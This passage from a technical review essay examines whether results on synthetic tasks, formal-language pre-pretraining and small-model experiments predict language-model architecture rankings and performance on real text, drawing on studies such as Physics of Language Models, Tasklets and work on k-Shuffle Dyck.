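3. Differences between small models persist in larger models with more training.
4. Real language has a fixed distribution for a model to be close to.
5. Users want a model that is close to it.

Evidence exists for and against each of them.

### Shared difficulties

Some synthetic tasks have an obvious counterpart in language. In associative recall, a model reads pairs such as A 2 C 3 F 9 and has to produce 3 when C appears again. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) identifies the counterpart as induction, the copying of sequences that occurred earlier in the text. For example, if a story has given a character's full name, the surname is a good guess the next time the first name appears.

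A stronger test is to train a model on a synthetic source first, which researchers call pre-pretraining, and see whether it then learns real language faster. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) pre-pretrained models with 160 million parameters on one of four formal languages, then trained them on about 665 million tokens of web text. The benefit depended on the structure of the source. Three of the languages consist of brackets that must all close. The best of these, k-Shuffle Dyck, has many types of bracket, and pairs of different types may cross, as in ([)]. It reduced the loss on web text by more than the same amount of additional web text did. The fourth language, in which the second half of each string copies the first, did not reduce the loss, and random strings increased it.

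In a larger experiment with a billion-parameter model and about 1.6 billion tokens of web text, k-Shuffle Dyck let the model reach the same loss with 33 per cent fewer tokens in total. Hu and colleagues suggest that a good source needs nested dependencies like those in grammar, and that transformers must be able to learn it in a way that extends to longer strings. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found a language that transfers better than k-Shuffle Dyck but does not meet the formal version of the second condition.

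Fittschen and colleagues investigated what the model carries over. They first trained transformers with 127 million parameters on one of several sources, then replaced everything tied to the vocabulary with random values and trained the models on English. After 10 million words of English, the best result for each source was:

| First source | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|
| English | 45% |
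| Turkish | 37% |
| German | 35% |
| Grammatical categories of English words, without the words | 20% |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 11% |

Most of the advantage from English came from an induction circuit. In this circuit, one attention head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A later head uses these marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Fittschen and colleagues copied the first layer and six such heads from a model trained on English into an otherwise random network. After 30 million words, this network had 79 per cent of the full advantage, compared with 37 per cent when they copied six random heads. They also built the circuit by hand, without copying any weights, and that network reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full trained model and 88.4 with no first stage.

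The hand-built induction circuit contains no knowledge of English, so its benefit shows that a skill learnable from a meaningless source helps with English. But the model trained on k-Shuffle Dyck had no induction circuit, so its smaller advantage must have had some other cause, and it is still uncertain why bracket languages help.

Synthetic sources also omit some of the difficulties of real language. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (2025) reports that good recall in language depends on both a model's memory capacity and its ability to adjust how much memory it uses within a text. A test with a fixed number of pairs to remember may not require such adjustment.

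A trained language model makes a richer source than a grammar, as GPT-2 did in the study of rare sentences, but its text also differs from real language. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) compared model-written dialogues with real conversations. The vocabulary matched, but the generated syntax was much less fragmented than real speech. A model could have a gap of zero on such a source and still handle interrupted sentences badly. In a pilot study, fine-tuning on real dialogues brought a small model's output closer to the statistics of real speech, so the problem may be partly fixable.

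Researchers disagree about which tasks to test models on. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) excludes recall and copying because small, shallow models solve them easily, but other researchers have built their main tests around these tasks. Part 4.1 uses five other tasks. In one, the model must follow a chain of up to 16 links without writing down the intermediate steps. Another measures how many facts from invented biographies a model can store per parameter.

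### Rankings of architectures

Even if a synthetic source contains the same difficulties as real language, it may contain them in different proportions. If architecture A is better at recall and B is better at counting, a test made up mostly of counting favours B, but A will have the lower loss on text where recall matters more often.

The best-known attempt to predict rankings is by Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*. They tested 21 architectures, each with only two blocks of layers, on six tasks: three kinds of recall, copying while ignoring noise, compressing a sequence into one token, and memorising a fixed table. They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and estimated the best perplexity an architecture could reach with a given amount of computation.

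Among variants of the Hyena architecture, higher average scores on the synthetic tasks went with lower perplexity on real text at every compute budget. This evidence is useful because the synthetic tests take minutes. However, the variants added components such as attention and mixtures of experts, which already had a good record in language models. A second check compared the Mamba architecture with a version that also contained attention. The synthetic scores ranked the two correctly, but a random guess would have had an even chance of doing the same.

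Poli and colleagues describe the correlation between synthetic scores and performance on real text as noisier across different kinds of architecture. They also found that the ranking on real text depends on how the text is split, so a single synthetic score for each architecture cannot predict the rankings for both single bytes and longer tokens. When the models read single bytes, the standard transformer did worse than every alternative they tested, including some without attention.

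Later work often omits these qualifications. For example, *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) justifies using the same tasks on the grounds that their ranking predicts performance in large-scale language modelling. The paper's new designs may be good, but the correlation it relies on is strongest for variants of one design.

The choice of synthetic tasks can determine which architecture scores best. In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained 24 architectures with 150,000 to 200,000 parameters on 16 synthetic tasks. Attention did best on recall. On state tracking, which requires keeping a running sum or combining a series of rearrangements, the older LSTM and GRU networks did much better than the rest, while attention and the newer recurrent designs had almost no success. Six of the 16 tasks test recall or copying and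 two test state tracking. If six tested state tracking and two tested recall or copying, any overall count would favour the older networks.

Their scoring also exaggerates some of the differences. On most tasks, an answer counts only if every scored position is correct. With 128 positions, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time at each position, independently, gets a whole sequence right only 28 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it almost never does. A model that scores near zero may therefore still have considerable partial skill, which a measured gap would show.

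*Tasklets* does not compare its results with real language, but results on the random automata described earlier suggest that synthetic rankings of architectures may not hold for real language. LSTMs had smaller gaps than transformers on those automata, although transformers replaced LSTMs in language modelling years ago. Modelling an automaton mainly requires tracking a state, which LSTMs do well. The gaps were real, but they would have been a poor basis for choosing an architecture for English because they favoured the LSTM.

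### From small models to large ones

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) is the most direct test of whether synthetic findings hold at larger scale. The original findings came from synthetic tasks and models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens of real text.

Many of the findings concern Canon layers, which compute a weighted sum of the internal representations of each token and the three tokens before it, then add the sum to that token's representation. Others concern linear models, which replace attention with a memory of fixed size. GLA is a simple linear model, and GDN is a more elaborate one that can correct what it has stored.

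| Finding in small models on synthetic tasks | Real text, 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Real text, 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched pair |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN | Equal, but within noise | Average scores within 0.3 points |
| Linear models retrieve facts poorly from context | Gap visible, less convincing | Clear gap |
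| Linear models learn multi-step reasoning more slowly | All models fail | Almost all models close to guessing |

An 8-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers matched the ordinary transformer's final score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving, after training on about 28 per cent fewer tokens. The smaller-scale experiments had missed this benefit because random variation between runs was as large as the effect. A negative result on real text may therefore simply mean that the experiment was too small.

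The same reasoning could be used to dismiss any negative result for a synthetic finding. In the multi-step test, the prompt contains three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, a statement that they were born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must give one of those years without intermediate steps. Guessing is right a third of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 per cent, and every other model was within five percentage points of guessing. Allen-Zhu concludes that such runs are too small to compare architectures on this skill. That is reasonable, but the prediction about multi-step reasoning remains untested on real text, and testing it would require specifying the scale at which the difference should appear.

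At least one generalisation from the synthetic tasks did fail. Part 4.1 states that the design of Canon layers "never hurts performance". In Part 4.2, adding them to Mamba2, another linear model, lowered its MMLU score from 45.4 to 43.1 at 1.3 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu calls this a genuine regression, because the score stayed lower throughout the second half of training. But most of the findings the larger runs could test held up. The main weakness of the evidence is that one researcher designed the synthetic tasks, the layers and the large-scale comparison.

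Results from pre-pretraining have been less durable. In Fittschen and colleagues' experiment, English had a large early advantage over k-Shuffle Dyck, but it disappeared as training continued because a network that starts from random weights soon forms its own induction circuit. k-Shuffle Dyck was slightly ahead after 100 million words, and after 300 million its lead was larger than the variation between runs, so any ranking of the sources would depend on when training stopped.

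Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that gains from synthetic training can also depend on a weak baseline. They reproduced a 5.4 per cent reduction in perplexity from training first on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that evolve by random local rules. When they gave the token representations much smaller starting values, both models improved, but the one without synthetic training improved more, and the difference disappeared.

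They also separated two questions that earlier studies had often mixed. Synthetic training added to training on natural text helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million natural tokens, but not when it had a billion. When synthetic training had to share a fixed compute budget with natural text, it never gave a lower loss than natural text alone, even when the model had only 100 million natural tokens and had to train on them repeatedly.

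These results seem to conflict with the 33 per cent saving that Hu and colleagues reported at 1.6 billion tokens. The two studies used different optimisers and starting values, and the difference in their controls may also have contributed. For their control, Hu and colleagues trained on additional web text as a separate stage, then restarted the learning-rate schedule. Stern and colleagues found that resetting the optimiser between two stages of natural text raised the final loss, so they trained their own control in a single run. A control weakened by a reset would make the bracket language look better than it is.

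*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), a replication with several languages, found gains that varied with the language, model size and run. The evidence is more favourable for noisy data. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) first trained models on sequences generated by a recurrent network. With 50 per cent noise in the natural text, this lowered perplexity on a word-prediction test from 797 to 590, a difference of nearly five standard errors. Without noise, perplexity fell from 405 to 338, but with three runs each, this difference was just under two standard errors and could still be due to chance.

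### Whether language has one distribution

A synthetic source has fixed probabilities, whereas English varies with the speaker, the subject and the date. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that the entropy per word of spoken American English is about 75 per cent higher than that of written American English. Both estimates extrapolate from contexts of one to six words, and both are probably too low because most six-word contexts occur only once in a limited corpus. But if the difference is roughly right, no single entropy value can serve as the lower bound on a model's cross-entropy for all English.

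The gap can still be defined when the text is varied. If an experimenter draws 70 per cent of the documents from writing and 30 per cent from speech, the mixture is itself a distribution with its own entropy. That entropy exceeds the weighted average of the two separate entropies by at most 1 bit per document, because 1 bit is enough to identify which kind of text a document is. For documents of 1,000 tokens, this is at most 0.001 bits per token.

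English as a whole has no true proportion of writing to speech, so someone has to choose one, and the choice can change which model is closer to the source. Suppose model A has a gap of 0.05 nats per token on writing and 0.20 on speech, while model B has a gap of 0.10 on both. Ignoring the tiny correction for the mixture, A is closer if more than two thirds of the tokens come from writing, and B is closer if less than two thirds do.

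Language also changes. Web pages from August 2026 contain names and events that nobody could have predicted from text written a year earlier. A model's extra loss on those pages comes partly from its errors and partly from changes in the world. An experimenter can build similar changes into a synthetic source, as in the tests that draw new parameters for every sequence, but has to decide how quickly and in what way the source changes, and nobody knows the corresponding rule for real language.

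The probability of a long text also raises a philosophical problem. We can estimate how often "the" follows "of" by counting, but a particular novel was written only once, so the probability of its last page given all the earlier ones is not an observable frequency. We can still treat it as a reasonable degree of expectation, which better models approximate more closely. But its value depends on what we assume about the author, whereas a grammar or a Markov chain fixes the value exactly.

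### Closeness and usefulness

Models with lower loss often perform better. When Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to transformers, perplexity fell on both test texts and all four summary measures of accuracy rose, at all four combinations of model size and training length. Loss was a good guide to accuracy in this comparison, where the two models had nearly the same design.

Synthetic results were a much poorer guide when the designs had different kinds of memory. At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with Canon layers had a perplexity of 9.19 on Wikipedia text and GDN with Canon layers had 9.20, a difference of about 0.001 nats per word. Allen-Zhu then gave models five plain statements of people's birth years, spread through 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. Both 8-billion-parameter transformers answered correctly more than 97 per cent of the time, compared with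 68 per cent for the best linear model of that size.

An average loss can easily hide such a weakness. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a fact stated much earlier, and a model's loss on each such token is 3 nats higher because it has not retained the fact. Its average loss rises by only 0.003 nats, and slightly better prediction of ordinary words would cancel that increase. But for someone asking questions about a long document, those rare tokens may matter more than all the others.

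Different tests of the same skill can also give different results. A popular retrieval test hides an artificial sentence about a "magic number" in a long text, and the linear models did almost perfectly on it with 500 tokens of text. When the task was to retrieve ordinary birth years from the same amount of text, the accuracy of the linear models with 1.3 billion parameters fell to as low as 72.5 per cent. Allen-Zhu suggests that the artificial sentence stands out, which gives the model a strong signal to remember it. A synthetic test can therefore overstate a skill if the important information is unusually easy to recognise.

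Users may not want a perfect imitation of human text. A perfect model of the web would repeat mistakes and rumours as often as people write them, and might follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Developers therefore train their models further to follow instructions and give helpful answers, which usually raises the loss on human text. A larger gap in the finished product may be a deliberate result of that training.

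Synthetic scores are no substitute for testing a trained model on real tasks. *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (2025) further trained existing language models on artificial graph problems. The correlation between their performance on these problems and their average performance on real-world tasks was −0.336. With fewer than about 35 results, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance, so it does not show that synthetic training is harmful. But it gives no reason to expect the model with the best synthetic score to be the most useful.

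Synthetic tests are also hard to use for ranking deployed models, because an outside tester usually can't retrain a company's model from scratch on a new source and has to put the sequences in the prompt instead. The gaps reported in this literature mostly measure how well a model has learned a source from training on it, whereas a prompt test measures how well the model infers the source from a few examples, starting from a prior that the tester does not know. This is one reason the chat models' errors on the swap task were not comparable with those of the small model trained for it. Even if testers solved this problem, the ranking of two chat models could reverse when the source changed, as it does for LSTMs and transformers between state tracking and recall.
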